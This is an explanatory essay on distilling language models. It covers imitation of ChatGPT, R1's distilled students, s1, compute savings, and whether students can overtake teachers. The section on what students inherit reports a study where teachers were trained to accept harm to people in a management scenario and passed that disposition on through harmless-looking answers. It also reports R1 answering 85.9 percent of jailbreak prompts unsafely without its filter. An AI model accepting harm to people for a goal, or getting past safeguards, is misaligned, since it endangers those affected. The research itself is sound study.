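A developer could test whether new human data is necessary or just cheaper than extra computing by training two models with the same computing budget. One would get newly commissioned rubrics and environments in a field such as tax law, where no program can check most of the work. The other would get only the human data the developer already owned, plus tasks and rubrics written by its best model. Experts who had not worked on either model would grade the results, and the developer would then repeat the comparison with several times the computing. If human data is just cheaper, the second model should trail slightly at first and catch up with the extra computing, but if human data is necessary, the second model should stay behind.

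Outsiders can't run that experiment, but vendors could publish a useful substitute, the number of hours of expert work it takes to bring each generation of models up to a fixed standard in a new occupation. Total spending is a poor guide to this. If the hours per occupation halved each year while developers tripled the number of occupations they trained for, spending would still rise by half.

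## How much a weaker model gains from a stronger model's output

Outsiders can test how much a follower gains by copying a stronger model, though not how much the frontier needs new human data. They train an open model on the stronger model's output and see how much its scores improve. In 2023, models trained this way picked up a lot of the stronger model's style but gained very little ability. In 2025, when they began copying reasoning traces, they gained a lot of ability too.

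### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

After Alpaca, many people in the technology industry concluded that open models would soon match commercial ones at little cost. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, to imitate ChatGPT. The researchers used ChatGPT output that was already free online, collecting about 50,000 conversations from a sharing site, 27,000 answers from an existing dataset and 10,000 exchanges from Discord. They trained on up to 150 million tokens.

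About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written them. They rated roughly 70 percent of the student models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than the models they started from, and more training data didn't help.

The student models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13 percent of the time. After 150 million tokens of training, it used one 81 percent of the time, close to the 83 percent for ChatGPT itself when asked again. In one example, a student model explained a reinforcement learning algorithm in the same layout as ChatGPT, but the explanation was completely wrong. A crowd worker without the relevant expertise could easily miss the error.

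Training on one kind of question worked much better. ChatGPT wrote 6,000 questions, with answers, modeled on ten from Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. ChatGPT itself scored 31 on the test.

| Student | Before copying | After general conversations | After 6,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on the narrow data closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger student and ChatGPT. Six thousand answers can't contain many of the facts needed for the test, so the students probably learned to give facts they already had in the short form that the test accepts.

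Gudibande and colleagues took a similar view of fine-tuning in general. They argued that a model gets its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and a small sample of its conversations couldn't pass that knowledge on. They advised open developers to build better base models (models fresh from pretraining). They thought a developer with a strong enough base model could use imitation instead of paying people for fine-tuning data. Two years later, open developers had much stronger base models.

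### Copying R1's reasoning

To make the training set for its distilled models, DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 attempt each reasoning question several times, and kept only the correct attempts. This gave about 600,000 examples, mostly maths and code. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. The full set had about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as much text as Gudibande and colleagues' largest set.

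DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open models on it, with no reinforcement learning. The table gives the scores *DeepSeek-R1* reports on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, 500 competition problems of varying difficulty from the MATH set, and GPQA's 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Student's size | Base model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
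| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| 14 billion | Qwen2.5 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 32 billion | Qwen2.5 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 70 billion | Llama 3.3 | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| R1 (the teacher) | | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o, which scored 9.3 percent on AIME and 74.6 percent on MATH. A student's performance depends on both its size and what it learned before distillation. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen, a maths-specialised version, did better on both tests than the slightly larger Llama. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better on AIME than a Qwen a fifth of its size.

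DeepSeek also tested whether the 32-billion-parameter Qwen could do as well without a teacher, by training the same base model with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps on maths, code and science. That model scored 47.0 percent on AIME and 55.0 on GPQA, compared with 72.6 and 62.1 for the distilled one. Copying also took much less compute. DeepSeek reports using 5,000 GPU-hours to make its fine-tuning data and 101,000 to train R1-Zero, its model trained without demonstrations. But DeepSeek did not try reinforcement learning after distillation, which it expected to raise the students' scores substantially. The experiment therefore supports copying as a first step for a small model, but it doesn't show how much a follower can gain from the later stages that Lambert emphasises.

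### How a thousand examples can be enough

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to make a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. To choose most of the final 1,000 examples, they removed questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then sampled evenly across subjects, favouring questions with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

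The table compares their results with those of other models of the same size. Two of these, Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B, are also open models that learned from a stronger model's traces.

| Training of a 32-billion-parameter model | Examples | Teacher's AIME score | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, no traces | 0 | | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Gemini's traces, chosen at random | 1,000 | 60.0% | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
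| Gemini's traces, chosen with care | 1,000 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Gemini's traces, all of them | 59,000 | 60.0% | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |
| QwQ's traces (Sky-T1) | 17,000 | 50.0% | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| R1's traces (Bespoke-32B) | 17,000 | 79.8% | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| R1's traces (DeepSeek) | 800,000 | 79.8% | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

Training on a thousand well-chosen traces raised the model's AIME score from 8 of 30 problems to 15, and 58,000 more traces added only one. The test is so short that Muennighoff and colleagues estimate the full set's true advantage at anywhere from −13 to +20 percentage points, so the extra traces may have helped more than it seems. The choice of teacher seems to have mattered more than the number of examples. Except for the student trained on randomly selected traces, every student reached about 80 to 90 percent of its teacher's AIME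 score, and the one trained on 17,000 traces from R1 scored higher than the one trained on 59,000 from Gemini.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model fine-tuned on just 817 problems. The researchers started with tens of millions, used a small Qwen model to remove the easy ones, and kept only those that R1 and other strong models often failed. The fine-tuned model scored 57.1 percent on AIME and 94.8 percent on MATH. They compare it with an earlier model that had about 100 times as much fine-tuning data and scored 6.5 and 59.2 percent. That baseline is weak, since Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scores 26.7 and 84.0 percent with no reasoning data. *LIMO* is also a less direct test of distillation, because the researchers gathered official solutions to the problems as well.

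Both groups explain these results much as Gudibande and colleagues explained theirs. They say the model has already learned the mathematics in pretraining, and a few examples are enough to teach it to work through a problem at length and check itself. Ye and colleagues write that Llama 2 trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3, by their account, used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. If so, fine-tuning had much more to draw on in the base models of 2025 than in LLaMA in 2023.

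Two details of the s1 experiment support this explanation. A grading model judged only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 solutions correct, but the student still improved, so it can't have been learning mainly from the answers. The researchers also raised its AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7 percent without any more training. Whenever the student was about to end its reasoning, they blocked it and added the word "Wait", which made it check its work.

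The small numbers are slightly misleading, because the researchers had Gemini write all 59,000 traces before they picked 1,000. Using fewer traces cut fine-tuning from 394 GPU-hours to 7, but it didn't reduce the computing needed to generate them. The choice of traces also mattered, since a random selection scored only 36.7 percent on AIME.

If a thousand examples are enough, a large developer could easily afford to have experts write them. But a stronger model may be a better source for this kind of training, as well as a cheaper one, because people may not be able to write the same kind of example. An expert's solution to a competition problem is usually short and leaves out the false starts, while R1's maths examples average about 6,000 tokens, including its revisions. DeepSeek says student models that copy a strong model consistently do better than those trained directly on human data.

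### Why smaller students end up further behind

In DeepSeek's table, the smallest student lost much more on some tests than on others. It scored 83.9 percent on MATH, about the same as the undistilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen, but only 33.8 percent on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25 percent. A small model can store fewer facts, and a trace that uses a fact without explaining it doesn't help a student that never learned it. This agrees with the 2023 results, in which the students also failed to pick up their teacher's knowledge.

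Small students are also less reliable. If a problem takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins the answer, a student that makes a mistake on each step with probability $e$ solves the problem with probability $(1-e)^{100}$.

| Mistakes per step | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 74% |
| 0.6% | 55% |
| 1.2% | 30% |

These are close to the AIME scores of the 32-billion, 7-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen students. So a small difference in reliability per step can explain a large difference in scores. Real students sometimes correct their mistakes, so the example exaggerates the effect, but DeepSeek's figures suggest that reliability is a large part of the problem. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each question, the 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 55.5 to 83.3 percent, the same as the 32-billion-parameter student's. The smallest student's score rose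 only to 52.7 percent, so it probably lacked more than reliability on many problems.

The same limit affects small models trained without a teacher. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As the answers got longer, they became repetitive.

### How much computing distillation might save

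Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examines whether distillation could make up for a shortage of chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The essay guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the computing a follower needs several-fold, but not enough to close that gap.

DeepSeek's distilled student with 1.5 billion parameters matches an undistilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen on MATH, though it is about 21 times smaller. Matching that Qwen on GPQA takes a 7-billion-parameter student, which is less than 5 times smaller. Epoch AI finds a similar difference in pretraining compute, with students needing several times less for GPQA and orders of magnitude less for MATH. It considers the size of that difference suspicious. A student can look very efficient on tests that resemble the traces it was trained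 on and much less so on others, so Epoch AI looked for evidence from broader sets of tests.

Epoch AI found two rough examples. Olmo 3, the open model that Lambert worked on, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with 6 times fewer tokens. Its developers also used many methods other than distillation, so Epoch AI treats 6 as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. The other example is OpenAI's "mini" models. Judging by their speed, Epoch AI thinks they could have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. But the mini models do worse on other tests, especially those that depend on recalling facts. OpenAI can also use its teacher models' output probabilities, which a follower usually can't.

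One of these examples measures tokens and the other parameters, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it isn't clear how either converts into computing. It also doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities, and agrees with Lambert that a follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning. If distillation cuts the computing a follower needs by a factor of three, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing still has an effective disadvantage of about 3.3 to 1, or 2 to 1 if the factor is five.

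Even that assumes the saving applies to all of a follower's computing. Epoch AI also reports that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing on experiments than on final training runs. If final runs take 30 percent of a follower's computing, and distillation cuts that to a fifth but does nothing for the experiments, the follower's total computing would fall by only 24 percent. To come near the several-fold figure, distillation would have to save experiments too, for example by giving the follower a recipe that works the first time.

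### What people still supply

The students in these experiments needed few or no new human demonstrations, but they did need questions, nearly all of which people had written for other reasons. The largest source for s1 was a collection of 30,660 maths problems from websites, and the researchers added 182 questions from the qualifying exams for Stanford's statistics PhD. DeepSeek gathered 7,655 problems from two programming contest sites. A follower can find good maths and programming questions for free because people enjoy competitions and schools set exams. Nobody publishes thousands of hard questions about handling insurance claims, so a follower has to commission them, take them from its users, or have a model write them.

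A follower that trains on DeepSeek's data also benefits from work it doesn't see. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, so DeepSeek hired annotators to rewrite some of it in a more natural style, had a model rewrite more the same way, and had people check the results. It used those examples to start R1's training, and the distilled students copied the style. For the contest problems, DeepSeek had a model write test cases, then checked them against correct and incorrect programs.

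Followers also need people who can judge how good the student model is. Gudibande and colleagues' crowd workers were impressed by confident wrong answers, and GPT-4 showed the same pattern when used as a judge. The researchers concluded that developers increasingly need subject experts to write hard test questions and judge the answers. A follower that saves money on demonstrations may have to spend some of the savings on evaluation.

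Models may be able to take over more of the question writing. Lambert considers prompts the hardest part to get, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Distill*, trained a model to write them for a particular student and teacher. Their method is for on-policy distillation. The question writer starts as a copy of the student and learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward depends on how much useful correction each question produces. At each token of the student's attempt, the score is

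$$s_t = \min\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right)\omega_t$$

Here $\delta_t$ measures how much the teacher's and student's predictions for the next token differ, and $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed scale for that difference. The last factor, $\omega_t$, is the probability that the teacher gives to the student's most likely tokens. An easy question scores close to zero because the two models' predictions are similar. A question that is much too hard for the student also scores low, because the teacher favors tokens to which the student gives little probability. If $\omega_t$ is 0.1, the score can't exceed 0.1. If $\delta_t$ is 80 percent of $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ and $\omega_t$ is 0.9, the score is 0.72. The full reward adds up the scores over the attempt, with deductions for long attempts and for questions that resemble each other.

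The researchers tested the questions on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, and averaged the scores over six maths tests.

| Questions used for distillation | Student's average score | Share of the gap to the teacher closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 0% |
| Written by an untrained copy of the student | 41.1 | 68% |
| Generated by two earlier methods | 42.1 and 42.3 | 72% and 73% |
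| Real questions | 43.0 | 76% |
| Real questions, filtered by disagreement | 44.1 | 81% |
| Written by the trained question writer | 46.2 | 90% |
| (The teacher itself) | 48.4 | 100% |

Questions from the trained writer worked better than the real ones and needed no reference answers. Even questions from the untrained copy closed two thirds of the gap, and Sun and colleagues cite earlier findings that a single question can recover much of the benefit of a large set. So a follower doing on-policy distillation in maths may not need people to write questions.

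However, the method won't help a follower copy Claude, because it needs the teacher's probabilities. It also rewards disagreement with the teacher without checking which model is correct, so it is only as good as the teacher.

### What students inherit besides skill

DeepSeek had R1 reason in the first person because users liked it, and acknowledged that this could lead people to trust the model too much. Anyone who trains a model on R1's traces copies that decision. Other inherited habits are useful. Gudibande and colleagues' student models became less toxic as they copied more of ChatGPT's output, because they learned to decline the requests it declined.

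A follower may not be able to find such habits just by reading the training data. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model using 22 short scenarios, each ending in a decision. When a goal conflicted with people's safety, one version learned to accept the risk of harm and the other learned to avoid it. On a test where the model acts as a manager and must choose between meeting an objective and avoiding a stated risk to people, the first avoided harm 25 percent of the time and the second 56 percent. The two versions scored almost the same on a general knowledge test.

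Both teachers then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that both had answered correctly. The answers contained no harmful requests or refusals. Tang and Yen trained students from other model families or generations on these answers, then gave the students the management test.

| Student | Harm avoided, harm-avoiding teacher | Harm avoided, harm-accepting teacher | Gap in points | Gap after leaving out 2% of tokens |
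|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 | 9.5 |

The last column comes from an attempt to find the source of the difference. At about 2 percent of positions in an answer, the two teachers would choose different words. The words were ordinary, such as "how" and "spread" for one teacher and "hold" and "outcome" for the other. Leaving those positions out of training shrank the gap by 29 percent for one student and 59 percent for the other, while leaving out the same number of random positions didn't shrink it. The effect persisted when another model rewrote the answers, and it also appeared with on-policy distillation.

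Tang and Yen's experiment shows that correct, harmless-looking answers can change how a student behaves in situations the answers never mention. It doesn't show how much students inherit from the models that followers copy in practice, because Tang and Yen deliberately trained their teachers to differ. The effect was also weaker with teachers from the Mistral family, and one student of those teachers showed almost no difference. The students' willingness to answer plainly harmful requests didn't consistently follow their teachers', so the effect seems specific to the behaviour the researchers had trained.

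Anthropic is concerned that distilled models lose the safeguards of the models they copy. That is plausible when a follower collects only code and reasoning, because the student's training data then contains few refusals. Some safeguards are also separate from the model. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9 percent of prompts designed to get around its safety training, but to only 4.3 percent when DeepSeek's separate filtering system was on. A student trained on the model's text doesn't get the filter, so the follower has to build its own.

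Followers can also add safety training afterwards, but the results in Tang and Yen's experiments were mixed. Fine-tuning the students on safety examples made them avoid harm less often. Training them on pairs of better and worse answers made them avoid it more often, but with the same safety training, students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less than students of the unmodified teacher.

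## Whether a student can overtake its teacher

None of the six students that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces beat R1 on any of the three tests. A short mathematical argument predicts this result. It also seems to support the claim, which Lambert disputes in Interconnects, that Chinese models could never pass the American frontier because they learn by distillation. The reasoning is sound, but it rests on assumptions that developers can violate.

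### Why perfect copying ends at equality

Distillation adjusts the raw score $a_i$ that the student gives to each possible next token $i$. If the temperature is 1 and nobody supplies the correct answer, the loss that Hinton and colleagues used changes with each score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = q_i - p_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the student's probability for the token and $p_i$ is the teacher's. In the earlier example, the student gives *carrot* a higher probability than the teacher does, so training lowers the student's score for it. Once the student's probabilities match the teacher's for every token, every difference is zero, the loss is as low as it can get, and training stops changing the student.

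A student with the same probabilities as its teacher in every situation gives the same answers equally often, so on average it gets the same score on any test. If the teacher solves 30 percent of a set of problems and the developer alters the student so that it solves 31 percent, the student's probabilities no longer match the teacher's. The loss goes up, and further distillation undoes the improvement. Training on the teacher's text also moves the student toward the teacher's probabilities, but more slowly.

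The argument assumes that the student learns from everything the teacher writes, copies the teacher's mistakes as faithfully as its correct answers, and learns from nothing else.

### Training only on the teacher's successes

A developer can train the student only on the teacher's attempts that a verifier accepts, as DeepSeek did with R1. Because this removes the teacher's failures, the student learns from answers that are better on average than what the teacher normally produces.

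Suppose the teacher solves each problem in 30 percent of its attempts, and the developer collects eight independent attempts at each problem and checks them with a perfect verifier. All eight attempts fail with probability $0.7^8$, or about 6 percent, so the developer gets a correct solution to about 94 percent of the problems. A student that learned those solutions perfectly would solve about 94 percent of the problems on its first attempt, more than three times the teacher's rate.

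| Teacher's success rate on each problem | Problems with a correct solution after 8 attempts | After 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training a student only on the teacher's correct solutions can make the teacher's occasional successes reliable, but it doesn't help with problems the teacher always fails. If a teacher scores 30 percent because it always solves three problems in ten and never solves the other seven, more attempts will only produce more solutions to the same three.

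Real models fall somewhere between these two cases. Voting over 64 answers greatly raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, so many of its failures were on problems it could sometimes solve. With voting, the student beat R1, but the comparison is unfair because R1's score is for single attempts and would probably rise with voting too.

The 94 percent is also an upper limit, because it applies to the problems in the training set and a student usually does worse on new ones.

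### Averaging out mistakes

Even without a verifier, a student can beat a teacher whose mistakes are random. Suppose a teacher sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and gets 30 percent of them wrong at random. Nothing in a review shows whether its label is wrong, so the student best predicts the teacher's labels by giving the correct label a probability of 70 percent on every review. If the student sampled its answers from these probabilities, it would only be as accurate as the teacher, but if it always chooses the more likely label, it will be right every time.

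The result is different if the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern. If the teacher gets every sarcastic review wrong and every other review right, the student learns to misread sarcasm.

Using several teachers helps if they make different mistakes. If three teachers are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer is right 78 percent of the time, rising to 84 percent with five teachers. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority answer is right only 70 percent of the time.

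Hinton and colleagues tested this on speech recognition. A network like the one in Android's voice search classified 58.9 percent of short slices of speech correctly. They then trained ten networks of the same design from different random starting points, and averaging their predictions gave 61.1 percent. A single network distilled from that average, with some weight on the correct labels, got 60.8 percent, which was better than the network trained without a teacher but slightly worse than the average it was copying.

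Nakayashiki and Watanabe found something similar when they combined frontier models to predict what readers would highlight. Four models combined with sentence position scored 0.357, while the best single model, which was not among the four, scored 0.348. Their 8-billion-parameter student, distilled from all five models, did about as well as the best single model. A follower that copies several companies' models might therefore match the strongest of them in some fields. But Nakayashiki and Watanabe expect combining models to help less as models agree more. In Xiaomi's multi-teacher method, each specialist teaches only its own subject, so the method doesn't average them.

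In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018), a student beat a single teacher of the same size. *FS-BAN* (2022), a later paper that builds on the method, describes two steps. Researchers first train the teacher on labelled images in the ordinary way. They then train a student of identical design on the same images to predict both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities.

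Furlanello and colleagues reported that students significantly outperformed their teachers on both image and language tasks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images, their networks reached error rates of 3.5 percent and 15.5 percent, which were among the best results at the time. *FS-BAN* attributes the improvement partly to the teacher's probabilities for wrong answers and partly to its confidence in the right ones, which indicates how much weight the student should give each example. The students also had the correct labels, so they weren't only copying their teachers.

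### Students that are stronger than their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) reversed the usual arrangement in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by having small models supervise larger ones. They wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves, and the small models stood in for the people.

They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, then had it label new data, mistakes included. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those labels, and fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the measure they used, the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

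$$\frac{\text{student taught by the weak model} - \text{weak model}}{\text{same student taught with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60, the student it teaches scores 75, and the same student trained on correct labels scores 90, the share of the gap recovered is 0.5. A share of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

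The large models generally did better than the small models that taught them. One explanation, similar to the one Muennighoff and colleagues gave for their thousand traces, is that the large model acquired the skill in pretraining and the labels only show it which skill to use, which they can do even when many of them are wrong.

The share of the gap a student recovers depends on how far behind the teacher is. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) describes tests on OpenAI's image benchmark in which the teachers were copies of AlexNet, a much older network, stopped at different points in training so that their quality varied. The student recovered a large share of the gap when the teacher's accuracy was close to the 74 percent the student could reach with correct labels, and the share fell steadily as the teacher got worse.

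Too much training on weak labels can also make the student worse, because it starts to learn the labels' mistakes. Burns and colleagues added a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, which improved results on most of their datasets. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that the student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. This fits the equality argument, since a student that agrees with its teacher about everything performs no better than the teacher.

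### Weak teachers in pretraining

These experiments involved labels or fine-tuning. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) tested whether weak teachers can help in pretraining. Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers, in four sizes from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and on six amounts of text from 10 to 300 billion tokens. The student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens.

Like Hinton and colleagues, Lu and Liu trained the student on a mixture of the correct answer, here the next token of real text, and the teacher's probabilities. They tried six weightings of the two for each teacher, including one that used only the teacher's probabilities. Their baseline was the same student trained without a teacher on the same text in the same order, and it averaged 40.1 percent on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks.

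The gains in the table are relative, so a gain of 4.3 percent would raise the student's score from 40.1 to about 41.8 percent.

| Teacher's size | Teacher's training tokens | Teacher's own accuracy | Student's gain, best mixture | Student's gain, copying alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 10 billion | 34.9% | −0.5% | −8.6% |
| 0.7 billion | 30 billion | 37.8% | +1.3% | −4.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 50 billion | 39.9% | +1.5% | −0.9% |
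| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | 43.2% | +4.3% | +3.6% |
| 8 billion | 30 billion | 42.7% | +4.3% | +1.0% |
| 8 billion | 300 billion | 46.6% | +2.8% | +1.2% |

The teacher in the second row helped even though it was smaller than the student and had seen less text. The teacher in the third row differed from the student only in its random seed, so this is a pretraining version of Furlanello and colleagues' result. Both teachers helped only when the student also trained on real text. A student that only copied its teacher did worse than one trained without a teacher, which is consistent with the equality argument.

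The strongest teacher, the 8-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens of training, helped the student less than the same model did after 30 billion, although its own accuracy had risen by almost four points. Lu and Liu conclude that the teacher has to suit the student, and that a large, heavily trained teacher can be a poor match for a small student. The student still did better with the strongest teacher than with none.

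The gains are small, and the accuracy results are noisy. Lu and Liu also chose the best weighting separately for each kind of test, which makes the gains look larger. When they used one weighting for all the tests, the gain from the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher with 300 billion tokens fell from 4.3 to 3.2 percent.

The study also isn't evidence that a student can overtake a stronger teacher. The student was already more accurate than the weak teachers that helped it. When the gains are applied to its score of 40.1 percent, every teacher that clearly beat it without distillation stays ahead. The best-taught students reached roughly 41.8 percent, while their teachers scored 42.7 and 43.2 percent.

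### Reinforcement learning after copying

A verifier's reward doesn't depend on what the teacher would have written, so reinforcement learning can keep improving a student when distillation no longer can. Suppose a student has copied its teacher perfectly, and 5 of its 16 attempts at a problem are right. With DeepSeek's method, each right attempt gets a weight of +1.48 and each wrong one −0.67. Training then makes the right attempts more probable, and the student becomes more likely than its teacher to solve that problem.

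Problems the student never solves still contribute nothing to its training. But as it gets better at the others, it may begin to solve harder ones occasionally, and training can then use those too.

Whether reinforcement learning after copying takes a student past its teacher depends on how far behind the student starts. It added about 7 points to the score of Raoof and colleagues' student, but a student that starts 30 points behind needs much more. The teacher's developer can also keep training the teacher, so the follower has to do more useful reinforcement learning than the teacher has had, or do it more efficiently.

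A student may be able to get some of this improvement without a verifier. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, compared the teacher with the model it had been before reinforcement learning, and used the difference to estimate where more training would have taken it. If $p$ is the teacher's probability for a token and $r$ is the earlier model's, the student's target is proportional to

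$$p\left(\frac{p}{r}\right)^{k-1}$$

With $k=1$, the student's target is the teacher itself, and a larger $k$ moves the target beyond the teacher. For example, if the earlier model gave equal probability to a right step and a wrong one, and reinforcement learning moved the teacher to 80 percent for the right step, then $k=1.25$ gives the student a target of 85 percent. Yang and colleagues got their best results with that value of $k$. At $k=1.5$, training could become unstable, because the method also exaggerates any bad behavior the teacher learned.

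*D^2-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) therefore limits how far the target can move from the teacher at each token. Under the limit in most of its experiments, a group of tokens with a combined one-in-a-million chance under the teacher can have at most a combined 12 percent chance under the target.

Both groups used on-policy distillation with models from the Qwen family. The table shows average scores on competition mathematics, but they used different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within each group.

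| Researchers | Student's size | Teacher's size | Student before training | After ordinary on-policy distillation | After going beyond the teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 4 billion | 4 billion | 15.4 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 46.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | 4 billion | 30 billion | 15.4 | 42.6 | 45.3 | 59.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 30 billion | 8.8 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 59.7 |
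| Fang and colleagues | 4 billion | 8 billion | 19.6 | 27.6 | 47.2 | 77.8 |
| Fang and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 4.8 | 14.2 | 22.3 | 34.7 |
| Fang and colleagues | 8 billion | 30 billion | 27.4 | 38.9 | 46.3 | 78.4 |

Only the students in the first row passed their teacher. They were the same size as the teacher, which Yang and colleagues had made by applying reinforcement learning to a copy of the student. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's score only to 46.9, while the student reached 48.0 after 50 steps. This suggests the method can continue training with less compute. In the other five rows, the student started from a smaller model and stayed far behind its teacher, even where it improved greatly over ordinary distillation.

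The method in the first row is easier for a developer to use with its own models than for a follower to use with Claude. It needs the teacher's probabilities, and works better when it also has those of the teacher's earlier version. Companies that sell the strongest models provide neither.

### When Sonnet was ahead of Opus

Lambert thinks a commercial model has already passed its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude model, Sonnet, was for a time ahead of the larger Opus. Lambert thinks this happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. He argues that saying distillation could never let a Chinese model pass the American frontier is like saying Sonnet could never beat Opus. He still considers it unlikely that a Chinese model will pass the frontier this way, and says the outcome depends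 a lot on when each company releases its models.

Lambert's explanation is his own inference, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied it for 3.5 Sonnet. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, people had speculated that Anthropic built the model with synthetic data from an unreleased Opus 3.5. About a week after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Anthropic had not trained 3.5 Sonnet "in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". Anthropic had an interest in correcting the rumour, because it made Sonnet look much more expensive than the few tens of millions of dollars Amodei said it cost. But Amodei was in a position to know, while Lambert was guessing from outside the company and wasn't sure of the version.

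Sonnet could have passed Opus through better methods, without any distillation. In the same essay, Amodei guessed that better methods were cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of four each year. If so, a model trained a year later with a quarter of the computing would match the earlier one, and a model trained with half would beat it. To show that distillation was responsible, Anthropic would have to compare Sonnet with a version trained at the same time without Opus's output.

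### Passing one teacher and passing the frontier

A follower that passes its teacher can still be behind the newest model. Suppose a frontier developer releases a new model every four months, and each one scores 10 points higher than the last on some test. On the day the developer releases a model that scores 50, a follower starts copying it. Six months later, after some additional reinforcement learning, the follower releases a model that scores 55. It has beaten its teacher by 5 points, but the frontier developer has since released a model that scores 60.

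To catch up in that time, the follower would have to improve on its teacher by 10 points, as much as the frontier developer did in its next generation. Distillation doesn't help with that improvement unless the follower switches to the newer model as soon as it comes out, as MiniMax did with Claude. Lambert also says that frontier developers keep some models for internal use to generate synthetic data, so followers may not have access to the best teacher.

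A frontier developer can use its previous model to help train the next one, even though the previous model is weaker. Lu and Liu point out that the best available teacher for a frontier model often comes from the previous generation. OpenAI said it used data from smaller models to train GPT-4.5. The old model can supply labels, demonstrations and probabilities, while more computing power and real text make the new model stronger.

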